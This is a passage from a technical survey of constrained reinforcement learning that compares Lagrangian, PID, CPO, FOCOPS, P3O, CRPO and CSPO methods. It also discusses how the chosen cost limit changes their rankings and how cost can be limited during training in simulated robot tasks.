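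Real policies change gradually, but the multiplier still reacts late. If the probability *p* of taking route A changes by 0.1 × (1 − λ) in each round, within the range from 0 to 1, and the step size for λ is 0.1, then *p* eventually swings between 0 and about 0.5 in cycles of roughly 30 rounds. The multiplier rises as long as the cost is above the limit, even when the cost is already falling, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The robot then becomes too cautious, and the same delay happens in reverse. Stooke and colleagues observed oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

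### PID control

Engineers have long dealt with the same delay in machines such as heaters and motors. The usual remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, and Stooke and colleagues apply it to the multiplier:

$$\lambda_k=\big(K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\partial_k\big)^+$$

$$\Delta_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d,\qquad I_k=(I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)^+,\qquad \partial_k=\big(J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_{k-1})\big)^+$$

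The designer chooses the three *K* values, and (*x*)⁺ again means *x* if positive and 0 otherwise. The integral term, *K*_I *I*, is the ordinary Lagrangian update, and it keeps growing until the policy meets the limit. The proportional term depends on the current excess, so it falls as soon as the cost does. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is rising, even below the limit, which helps to prevent overshoot. It is zero when the cost falls, so it does not slow the return to safety.

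The gradual version of the two-route example shows why the proportional and integral terms work best together.

| Terms in use | Outcome for route A | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Integral only, *K*_I = 0.1 | Swings between 0% and about 50% of trips | Swings between 0 and about 2 |
| Proportional only, *K*_P = 1 | Settles at 50% | 2 |
| Both | Settles at 25% | 1 |

The policy stops changing only when λ = 1. With the proportional term alone, λ can stay at 1 only if the cost stays 1 above the limit. With both terms, the integral term holds λ at 1 once the cost settles at the limit, and the proportional term damps the swings. If the robot starts by always taking A, *p* comes within 0.01 of the right value after 13 rounds. This works only if the policy changes gradually. A robot that fully adapted to each multiplier, as in the first table, would still always take A or always take B.

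Stooke and colleagues explain the damping with an equation for how the policy's parameters move. If *f* is the negative of the return and *g* is the cost minus the limit, the ordinary method damps the motion through the matrix

$$A=\nabla^2 f+\lambda\nabla^2 g$$

which depends on how the return and cost curve. In the two-route example both are straight lines, so there is no damping at all. A proportional term of strength β adds β∇*g*∇*g*ᵀ to the matrix, and this addition can never reduce the damping.

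Their experiments on Safety Gym support the theory. On a task where a four-legged robot had to reach goals among dense hazards, they varied *K*_I over several orders of magnitude, with four training runs per setting. Without a proportional term, a large *K*_I removed the oscillations but lowered the return, because noise in the measured cost made the multiplier swing between extremes. With a proportional term, the cost was steady and the return stayed high over a wide range of *K*_I. In a separate test on a button-pressing task, a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

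Sootla and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a wheeled robot's Goal task, both had a return of 2.91. PID control reduced the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7, but the cost that the worst 1% of episodes exceeded rose from 64 to 83. PID control can damp oscillation, but its benefit depends on the task and the settings. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit also depends on the cost limit.

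### Keeping multipliers on a common scale

The right multiplier depends on the units of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the multiplier has to be ten times larger and takes longer to get there. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio

$$\beta_k=\frac{\lVert\nabla J_r(\pi_k)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_c(\pi_k)\rVert}$$

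With the correction, a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal influence on the update. Training on the Point robot's Goal task was then almost identical whether the rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. Without the correction, the three runs differed greatly.

When there are many constraints, one that takes a long time to satisfy can destabilise the rest of the learning. Roy and colleagues showed this by training an agent for 7.5 million steps under an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, and then for 2.5 million steps under a feasible one. The ordinary multiplier grew throughout the first stage, until the critic's errors diverged and the agent's performance collapsed.

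Their solution makes the weights on the reward and the *m* constraints add up to 1. For constraint *i*,

$$\lambda_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{a_0}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{z_j}},\qquad \lambda_0=1-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i$$

Training adjusts the values *z*ᵢ instead of the multipliers themselves. The weight on the reward is λ₀, and *a*₀ is a constant. One constraint can still dominate the update, but it cannot make it arbitrarily large. In the test with an impossible constraint, the critic's errors stayed bounded.

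The drawback is that the reward loses weight whenever the constraints gain it. With five constraints and *a*₀ = 0, the reward has a sixth of the total weight when every *z* is 0, but only 2.6% when every *z* is 2. This helps to explain why the agent with five requirements, described earlier, also needed a success constraint. In the version that did best, the reward's weight is the larger of λ₀ and the success constraint's multiplier. The same version worked with four behavioural constraints on a much larger video game map, although training took up to 50 million steps.

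### Constrained policy optimisation

Trust-region methods are designed to predict violations. The best known is CPO, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) introduced as the first general method of its kind guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraint at every update.

CPO's prediction uses the cost advantage *A*_c(*s*, *a*), which is how much more cost follows from taking action *a* in state *s* than from acting as the current policy usually would. For a new policy π, the exact change in cost is

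$$\text{change in cost}=\frac{\text{average of }A_c(s,a)\text{ under }\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

The average covers the states that the new policy visits, but there is no data on those yet, so CPO uses the states that the current policy visited. This is accurate when the two policies are similar, so CPO also requires their average KL divergence, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, to be at most δ. The policies that meet this requirement form the trust region.

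With thousands of network parameters, even this problem is too hard to solve exactly, so CPO simplifies it further. Let *x* be the change in the parameters, *g* and *b* the gradients of return and cost, and *c* the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit. For small changes, return and cost are roughly linear in *x*, and the KL divergence is roughly quadratic, with a matrix *H* of second derivatives. The update becomes

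$$\max_x\; g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12x^\top Hx\le\delta$$

Attaching a multiplier λ to the cost limit and τ to the trust region, and setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero, gives

$$x=\frac1\tau H^{-1}(g-\lambda b)$$

When both constraints bind, substituting *x* back into them gives the multipliers:

$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-c^2/s}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{\tau c+r}{s}$$

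where *q* = *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*, *r* = *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*b* and *s* = *b*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*b*. (The paper's appendix omits the factor of ½ on the trust region, so its formula has δ in place of 2δ.) If the limit does not bind, λ is 0 and CPO takes an ordinary trust-region step.

Sometimes no step inside the trust region can meet the limit. The largest reduction in predicted cost that one step can achieve is √(2δ*s*), so when *c* is larger than that, CPO ignores the return and takes the recovery step

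$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\;H^{-1}b$$

A policy with two parameters illustrates all these cases. Let *g* = (3, 4) and *b* = (0, 2), so increasing the first parameter raises only the return, and increasing the second raises both the return and the cost. Let *H* be the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, so each step has length at most 1.

| Current cost | Step | Predicted change in return | Predicted change in cost |
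|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below the limit | (0.6, 0.8) | +5 | +1.6 |
| At the limit | (1, 0) | +3 | 0 |
| 1 above | (0.87, −0.5) | +0.6 | −1 |
| 3 above | (0, −1) | −4 | −2 |

The last row shows a recovery step, after which the policy is still 1 above the limit. In the AutoCost experiments, CPO could not meet the impossible limit of −1, so it took recovery steps that worked only to reduce cost.

CPO recalculates its multiplier for each update, so the multiplier can't build up across updates and overshoot. If the delivery robot adjusts *p* directly, starting from 0, CPO raises *p* until the predicted cost reaches 1, at *p* = 0.25. The predictions are exact here because return and cost are both linear in *p*, but they are only approximate with neural networks.

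### How violations get through

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three reasons CPO's predictions can be wrong: the batch of data is a random sample, the linear and quadratic formulas are approximations, and *H* is too large to invert, so CPO estimates the products it needs with an iterative method. The predictions can also be wrong because the new policy visits different states from the old one.

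Sampling error alone can be large. At *p* = 0.25, each delivery has a cost of either 0 or 4, and the average cost over a batch of 100 deliveries has a standard error of 0.17. A policy exactly at the limit of 1 will therefore often appear to be 10% or 20% above or below it.

Achiam and colleagues bound the error from the change in visited states. If the update satisfies CPO's constraints before the linear and quadratic simplifications, then

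$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where that average is furthest from zero. Their experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which makes the second term about 5,600ε. The cost limits were between 0.1 and 10, so even an ε of 0.01 would permit a violation several times larger than the limit. The bound shows that smaller updates are safer, but it does not provide a useful guarantee at the settings they used.

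In practice, CPO relies on two safeguards. After computing a step, it shortens the step if necessary until the cost and KL divergence estimated from the sampled data are acceptable. Achiam and colleagues also add to the cost the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps, depending on the task. This provides a safety margin and gives the critic a signal to learn from before a violation occurs. They report that this addition almost completely compensated for the approximation errors.

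"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust-region updates. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training, but overshot and overcorrected before then. On one task, a four-legged robot learned to run at about update 350, and its cost rose sharply because the multiplier was too low for the new behaviour. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the simple Point robot safe but greatly reduced its return. These results support CPO's mechanism, though the Lagrangian method had no proportional or derivative term, and other comparisons have been less favourable to CPO.

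### FOCOPS: find the policy before fitting the network

Zhang, Vuong and Ross remove two of the three errors on their list by changing the order of the calculation. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, first ignores the neural network and asks which action probabilities would be best within the trust region and the limit. The answer has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

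*A*_r is the reward advantage. FOCOPS then trains the network to match these probabilities by ordinary gradient descent, with no need to invert *H*.

Suppose the current policy chooses equally between two actions. The first has reward and cost advantages of 1, and the second has −1 for both. With τ = 1.5, the formula gives the first action a probability of 79% when λ = 0, 50% when λ = 1 and 21% when λ = 2. A small change in λ therefore produces a small change in the target policy, unlike the switch between routes A and B.

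In practice, FOCOPS keeps τ fixed and updates λ with the ordinary Lagrangian rule, so it can still react late. It had the highest return on five of six tasks with a speed limit, over ten runs each. For the four-legged Ant, its return was 1,830, compared with 1,406 for CPO, and both stayed within the cost limit of 103. FOCOPS's average cost was slightly above the limit on two tasks, by 3% at most. It was also easy to tune, as removing the upper bound on λ reduced performance by only 0.3% on average, and using other values of τ reduced it by 7.4%.

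### P3O: penalise only the excess

A fixed penalty weight fails in the two-route example because it penalises all cost, including cost that the limit permits. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise only the expected cost above the limit. In its simplest form, their method, P3O, maximises

$$J_r(\pi)-\kappa\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

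For the delivery robot this is 6 + 4*p* − κ max(0, 4*p* − 1). The score rises with *p* up to *p* = 0.25 because there is no penalty. Beyond that point it falls if κ is above 1, so any fixed κ above 1 leads to the right policy.

More generally, Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ exceeds the multiplier at the solution. The designer therefore does not need to know that multiplier exactly in advance. However, a very large κ is harmful because the worst-case error from using the old policy's states grows in proportion to κ. P3O therefore limits each update by clipping both the reward and cost terms, as PPO does for reward. The designer can either raise κ gradually during each update or rescale the advantages so that one fixed κ works across tasks.

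P3O fails when the measured cost is too noisy. The penalty applies only when the measured cost is above the limit, so a policy near the limit may get the full penalty in one batch and none in the next.

### CRPO: switch between two goals

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses neither a multiplier nor a penalty weight. If the estimated cost is no more than a small tolerance above the limit, the algorithm takes a step to raise the return. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce the cost. If several constraints are violated, it can choose any one of them to work on. The steps can come from PPO or any other standard method.

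Suppose each update changes the delivery robot's *p* by 0.1, and the tolerance is 0.1. At *p* = 0.2 the cost is 0.8, so the next update raises *p* to 0.3. The cost there is 1.2, so the following update lowers *p* back to 0.2. CRPO saves only the policies within the tolerance and returns one of them at random, so after many updates it will almost certainly return one with *p* = 0.2 or less. This avoids returning the policy at *p* = 0.3 just because training stopped there, although the estimated cost of a saved policy can still exceed the limit by as much as the tolerance.

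CRPO switches goals immediately, while a Lagrangian method keeps penalising cost until its multiplier has fallen. Xu and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, CRPO's violation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* updates. The best rate they cite for a Lagrangian method with the same kind of function approximation is 1/*T*^(1/4). At these rates, cutting the violation tenfold would take 100 times as many updates with CRPO and 10,000 times as many with the Lagrangian method. The rates are upper bounds on the violation, so either method may need fewer updates in practice. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' method for peak costs switches between goals in a similar way.

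### Recent refinements

Some newer methods try to slow the rise in cost as the policy approaches the limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) analyses a barrier that becomes steeper as the gap between the current cost and the limit closes. When the current policy is within the limit and the update would raise the cost, the barrier is equivalent to letting each update use up at most a set fraction of the gap. With a limit of 25, a current cost of 15 and a fraction of 20%, the next update could raise the predicted cost by up to 2, and the one after that by up to 1.6.

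Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, instead improve the way back from a violation. Let *g* be the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the limit. If the cost is roughly linear in the network's parameters, the smallest change that removes the excess is

$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}\,\nabla g$$

When the cost changes steeply with the parameters, a small step is enough, and a large one would overshoot. When the cost is flat, the policy has to move further. CSPO builds this into the multiplier:

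$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,\max(0,g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the excess the correction aims to remove, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For an excess of 10 and α = 0.3, the extra weight is 0.75 when the gradient has length 2, but only 0.03 when it has length 10. The extra term resembles the proportional term in PID control, except that it adjusts its own strength and acts only above the limit. It disappears once the policy is within the limit, so it does not change which policy is best.

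Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per method. The table gives the return followed by the cost for five of these tasks. APPO is a Lagrangian method with an added penalty like CSPO's, but without the adjustment for steepness.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | APPO | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 23.1 / 24.3 | 6.4 / 25.1 |
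| Point Button | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 9.0 / 25.2 | 1.4 / 24.0 |
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 2,961 / 24.5 | 3,190 / 25.3 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,230 / 23.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 1,771 / 23.1 | 2,798 / 24.2 |

CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian's was within it on five. CSPO's return was higher than PPO-Lagrangian's by 3% on Ant, 9% on Point Goal and 12% on Point Button. The much larger gain on Hopper is less certain, because PPO-Lagrangian's results there varied widely between runs. On HalfCheetah, PID and FOCOPS both stayed within the limit and had returns around 40% higher than CSPO's.

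The comparison with APPO is the best test of the new idea, and it suggests a modest benefit on navigation. CSPO's return was 3% higher on Point Goal and 13% higher on Point Button. The comparison with PID is less informative. Spoor and colleagues obtained a return of 24.7 on Point Goal from a PID method, nearly four times the figure in the table, although its cost of 30.8 exceeded the same limit. This gap suggests that the PID settings mattered more than the choice between PID and CSPO.

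CSPO also has its own setting to tune, α. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.85 for walking robots and 0.3 for navigation, and proposed a rule that sets α automatically from the size of the violation. They acknowledge that sparse or discontinuous costs make the gradient noisy and the correction less effective.

The same experiments included C-TRPO, a 2025 algorithm related to CPO. Its trust region is meant to contain only safe policies, but the barrier that keeps unsafe policies out is based on predicted cost and can fail when the prediction is wrong. C-TRPO's average cost exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, reaching 34.8 on one of them.

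### What each method needs

All these methods need enough episodes per batch to estimate the average cost, which is hard when violations are rare. Their other requirements differ.

| Method | What it needs from the cost signal | What it needs from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | An average that is right over many batches, since errors in single batches partly cancel | Some policy must be strictly below it, or the multiplier may never settle |
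| PID | Low noise from one batch to the next, or smoothing, because two terms react to recent changes | The same as for Lagrangian methods |
| CPO | An accurate gradient as well as an accurate average | A small update must be able to reach it, or CPO stops pursuing return |
| FOCOPS | Accurate cost advantages for individual actions | In theory, the starting policy must already meet it |
| P3O | Accurate averages near the limit, where the penalty switches on | A penalty weight larger than the multiplier that the limit implies |
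| CRPO | An average accurate enough to show whether the policy is over the limit | Room for a tolerance, which the designer can subtract from the limit in advance |
| CSPO | A gradient whose length is reliable, which favours frequent or graded costs | Some policy must be strictly below it |

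## How does the chosen cost limit change which method works best?

Most comparisons of safe algorithms use a single cost limit per task, usually 25. The ranking at 25 may not hold at 10 or 400, because the limit affects how much return an agent must give up and how large its Lagrange multiplier has to become. Spoor and colleagues tested this by comparing three ways of setting the multiplier on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with two limits per task.

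### The slope of the return-cost frontier

The slope of the return-cost frontier *R*(*C*) is the extra return that one more unit of average cost *C* allows. The limit is restrictive where the frontier is steep, because tightening it slightly loses a lot of return there but little where the frontier is flat.

The slope also determines the multiplier. An agent with multiplier λ maximises *R*(*C*) − λ*C*, which is highest where

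$$R'(C)=\lambda$$

In the two-route example, the slope is 1 everywhere, which is why a multiplier of 1 suited every limit. On a curved frontier, a stricter limit needs a larger multiplier.

To trace the frontiers, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They trained ten agents per multiplier for 35 million steps each, then averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training. With another 60 runs per task to compare the three methods, the study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours of computing. They highlight three shapes:

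| Task | Shape of the frontier |
|---|---|
| Point Circle | Steep below a cost of about 20, then nearly flat |
| Point Button | Roughly the same slope throughout |
| Hopper | Steep below about 25, flatter up to about 300, then steep again |

The usual limit of 25 has a different effect on each task. On Circle, where the robot has to drive in a circle without leaving a safe zone, raising the limit from 25 to 150 increases return only slightly. On Button, return rises by about the same amount with each extra unit of cost.

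Hopper's curve can't be the true frontier, because an agent could do better than its flatter middle part by mixing policies from either side of it. The flattening probably comes from imperfect training or from how the researchers smoothed the curve.

Spoor and colleagues also found steeper slopes on the four speed-limit tasks than on the four navigation tasks, and concluded that the limits there are more restrictive. But the slope, like the multiplier, depends on the units of the reward, and returns on the speed-limit tasks are in the thousands. Comparing the percentage of return lost on each task would be fairer.

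### Which method was best at each limit

The three methods were a fixed multiplier (chosen from the earlier runs to match the limit), the ordinary gradient update, and PID control. Each cell below gives the return and then the cost, both averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the method with the highest return among those whose average cost was within the limit.

| Task and limit | Fixed | Gradient | PID | Best |
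|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 | Gradient |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 / 429 | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 | PID |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 | Gradient |
| Walker2d, 400 | 4,334 / 410 | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418 | Gradient |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 | PID |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 | Fixed |
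| Ant, 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 | PID |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 | Gradient |

The best method changed with the limit on three of these four tasks. No method was consistently best on the navigation tasks either, which had limits of 10 and 25. On Point Goal with a limit of 10, the gradient update stayed within the limit but had a return of only 6.6, while PID had a return of 22.3 at a cost of 27.5. With a limit of 25, no method met it on average.

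Some of these rankings could easily change. On Walker2d with a cost limit of 400, PID ranks below the gradient update because its cost was 4.5% over the limit, although its return was 20% higher. The results also varied greatly between runs. On HalfCheetah with the same limit, the fixed multiplier's cost averaged 284 with a standard deviation of 428, which is possible only if some measured costs were above 400.

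Loosening a limit can't lower the best achievable return, since every policy that meets a limit of 25 also meets a limit of 400. Yet on Ant, both automatic updates had a lower return at 400 than at 25. The PID runs at 400 had a standard deviation of 4,392, so at least one probably failed badly. The lower returns reflect unreliable training more than the best return achievable at each limit.

The fixed multiplier was supposed to show what the right weight achieves, but it often missed its target. At a limit of 25, its cost was between 0.5 and 6.3 on the speed-limit tasks and 4.8 on Circle. Spoor and colleagues attribute such deviations to smoothing. Choosing a fixed multiplier this way also takes a lot of computation, as it required 250 training runs per task.

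### Why a stricter limit can favour a faster update

The Point Goal result may have more to do with the PID settings than with PID control itself. Spoor and colleagues used the same settings throughout, with *K*_P and *K*_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. The multiplier started at 1 and changed once every 20,000 steps, or 1,750 times in all.

At a limit of 10, PID's final cost was 17.5 too high. If the excess had been that large throughout training, the integral term would have added

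$$17.5\times1{,}750\times0.0001\approx3.1$$

This would have brought the multiplier to about 4.1 by the end, but the fixed-multiplier runs suggest that a limit of 10 needs about 4.7. At a limit of 25, PID finished at a cost of 30.8. The same calculation gives a final multiplier of 2.0, but this limit needs about 2.3. In both cases, training may have ended before the multiplier was large enough.

A stricter limit can change which method works best because it needs a larger multiplier, which puts methods that update the multiplier slowly at a disadvantage. The same PID settings update the multiplier much faster on the speed-limit tasks, where the cost can exceed the limit by several hundred.

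Spoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their study provides little evidence about algorithms other than PPO. In a small check on Circle, they ran soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, five times at each of 15 multipliers. SAC's frontier had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO achieved the better trade-off. A measured frontier therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

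### Results at other limits

*OmniPiano* (2026), which introduces piano-playing tasks for simulated robot hands, also found that the effect of the limit depends on the algorithm. The cost was the power that the hands' motors used, and the limits were 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. CPO played less accurately under the two strict limits than under the two loose ones. Constrained update projection (CUP) was least accurate under the loosest limit, but with three runs per limit, this odd result could be chance. Neither method met the limit of 4.32 within five million steps.

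Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) introduced CUP in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*. CUP first changes the policy to raise return, then moves it to the nearest policy predicted to meet the limit. They tested it on a swimming robot with five limits between 10 and 30 and called it robust to the choice of limit. But their loosest limit was only three times their strictest, compared with 33 times in *OmniPiano*.

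In *HASARD* (2025), a set of tasks in which agents choose actions from camera images, PID control consistently met the cost limits and had the best results more often than any other method. PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to its limits, including when several different limits were tested on the first difficulty level, but it often had the lowest reward.

### Choosing the number

Spoor and colleagues recommend that researchers test each task at limits from both steep and flat parts of its frontier:

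| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| Point Circle | 20, 150 |
| Point Goal | 15, 40 |
| Point Button | 50, 150 |
| Point Push | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5, 400 |

The list doesn't include the usual limit of 25 for any task. The listed limits are meant to reveal differences between algorithms, not to recommend how much harm is acceptable. A limit of 400 lets a robot break the speed limit in 40% of the steps of a full-length episode.

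The two purposes can conflict. Li and colleagues, who learned cost functions from human preferences, set higher limits on harder tasks to make their comparisons informative. When they used a limit of 20 on every task, instead of 35 on Push and 40 on Button, the return of an agent trained on the true cost fell from 4.8 to 1.8 on Push and from 9.0 to 2.6 on Button. They concluded that 20 was too strict to tell the methods apart on these tasks. A designer who can't tolerate a cost above 20 still has to use that limit, and would want to know that so little return is possible.

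A limit can also be needlessly loose. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on a method that aims for zero cost, gave the competing methods a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, these methods used the extra allowance without earning much more reward. This is expected where the frontier is flat, because reducing cost further below the limit does not improve a constrained algorithm's objective. A designer can avoid setting the limit too loosely by starting with the highest tolerable limit and retraining with lower ones until the return falls noticeably.

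### One limit on two scales

A designer also has to know whether the software applies the limit to the plain total or to the discounted total. For a steady cost of *q* per step over *N* steps, the two are

$$\text{plain total}=qN,\qquad \text{discounted total}=q\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

The steady cost of 0.025 per step described earlier adds up to 25 over *N* = 1,000 steps, or about 2.5 when discounted with γ = 0.99. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses the same discounted conversion to turn an allowed rate of 0.1 unsafe actions per step into a limit of 10.

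OmniSafe, the package that Spoor and colleagues used, adds up the costs of each episode without discounting them. Its PPO-Lagrangian code updates the multiplier from the average of these totals, so the limit applies to the undiscounted total. The cost critic does use discounting, which affects how the policy responds to the multiplier. Safe Policy Optimization's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* describes the same arrangement.

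FSRL, another package, includes an off-policy algorithm that compares the limit with the critic's discounted predictions. Its code converts the limit automatically, turning 25 into 2.5 for an episode of 1,000 steps. A user who has already converted the limit by hand ends up with 0.25, ten times too strict.

The conversion assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode. Suppose a robot is safe for the first 500 steps and unsafe for the last 500. Its plain total is 500, but its discounted total from the start is about 0.65, well within a limit of 2.5. FSRL reduces this problem by averaging the critic's predictions over states from the stored data, which can come from any part of an episode.

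Mixing discounted and undiscounted costs causes more problems for algorithms that predict the next policy's cost. CPO does this by adding a predicted change to the current cost. If the current cost is a plain total and the change is discounted, a steady increase over 1,000 steps will look about ten times too small. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) calls the discounted approach "problematic when the cost constraint is undiscounted" and adapts CPO to limit the average cost per step, without discounting the current cost or the predicted change.

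### Training with a stricter limit than required

Because results vary between runs, Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need. On Hopper with a limit of 25, the gradient update's average cost was 24.5, with a standard deviation of 6.2. If the costs were roughly normally distributed, nearly half of the runs would exceed the limit, and practitioners would have to aim for an average of about 17 to keep 90% of runs within it.

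Keeping a margin below the cost limit reduces return by roughly the slope of the frontier multiplied by the size of the margin. A margin below a limit of 25 therefore loses a lot of return on Hopper, whose frontier is steep near that limit, while the same margin below a limit of 150 on Circle would lose almost none.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires measured the effect of a large margin by training a PPO version of Sauté RL with limits of 5 and 25 in 22 environments. The stricter limit reduced the average cost in all of them.

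| Task | Return / cost, limit of 25 | Return / cost, limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,711 / 17.5 | 2,704 / 3.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,793 / 17.1 | 2,743 / 3.7 |

On these two tasks, the margin reduced the return by at most 2%. On the others, the return was generally the same or lower, with clear gains only on Swimmer and Walker2d. The agents met the limit of 5 on five of the six speed-limit tasks but on none of the 16 navigation tasks. The margin can still be useful in navigation, because a designer who needs a cost of at most 25 can accept one somewhat above 5.

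A margin on the average cost may not control the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tried to bring the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes within 25. On Point Goal, they tested four kinds of stricter or tail-aware constraint. As the agents put more weight on cost, their return approached zero, but the average cost of the worst 10% stayed above about 130.

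On the two speed-limit tasks with the worst tails, Lagrangian agents trained with lower limits reached the target without a collapse in return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference from navigation depends on how often a policy can produce safe episodes with high return. Such episodes were common in the speed-limit tasks, but in navigation, safe episodes were either too rare or earned little.

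A designer can also calculate a margin for sampling error. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, add two terms to the measured cost before comparing it with the limit. One allows for data that earlier policies influenced, and the other, for *E* independent samples, is

$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{E}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(E-1)}$$

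Here *S* is the standard deviation of the samples, *R* is the range of possible values, and δ is the accepted chance that the margin is too small. Suppose each sample is the cost of one episode, between 0 and 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. For δ = 0.05, the margin is about 95 with 100 episodes, so no policy could meet a limit of 25. With 4,096 episodes, the margin falls to about 3.4. This kind of guarantee is therefore practical only with very large batches, which Lim and Yoo get by running many simulations in parallel.

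*Safety Modulation* (2025) instead starts with a looser limit than required. The limit begins at η times its final value *d* and falls linearly over a set number of training rounds. With η = 2 and *d* = 25, it starts at 50 and is 37.5 halfway through those rounds. This is meant to let the agent explore rather than settle early on an overcautious policy, and to avoid heavy penalties while the cost critic is still inaccurate. The looser limit allows the agent to do more harm early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a physical robot.

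## Can safety be kept during training, and what does that require?

The limit in a CMDP applies to the final policy, and neither Lagrangian methods nor CPO reliably keeps earlier policies within that limit.

Safety during training can mean that every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit, or that no step is ever unsafe. Most work on the problem aims for the second, stricter definition, which a program can check before each action rather than after the policy has run.

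### Critics that underestimate cost

Some of the harm during training comes from an error that an algorithm can partly correct. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that cost critics tend to underestimate costs. When the agent exceeds its limit, training favours actions with low estimated costs, including those whose estimates are too low by chance. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic independently estimates each at 8 or 12 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. Because later estimates build on earlier ones, the error can accumulate.

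During training, the critics of both CPO and PID control consistently underestimated the actual discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

Their correction, MICE, keeps a memory of recent states in which the agent incurred a cost. It then adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them:

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}}$$

Here *l*ᵢ is the distance to each of the ten most similar states in memory, and ξ is 0.001. A remembered state identical to the current one contributes 1 to the sum, and a state at a distance of 0.1 contributes 0.09. The weight on this extra cost rises when the critic underestimates and falls when it overestimates.

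Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, using six runs of ten million steps per method. On the four speed-limit tasks, MICE kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. Sauté RL was about as safe on those tasks but had a lower return. Simply making the critic more pessimistic did not work as well. When they replaced the memory-based cost with a constant, the return fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

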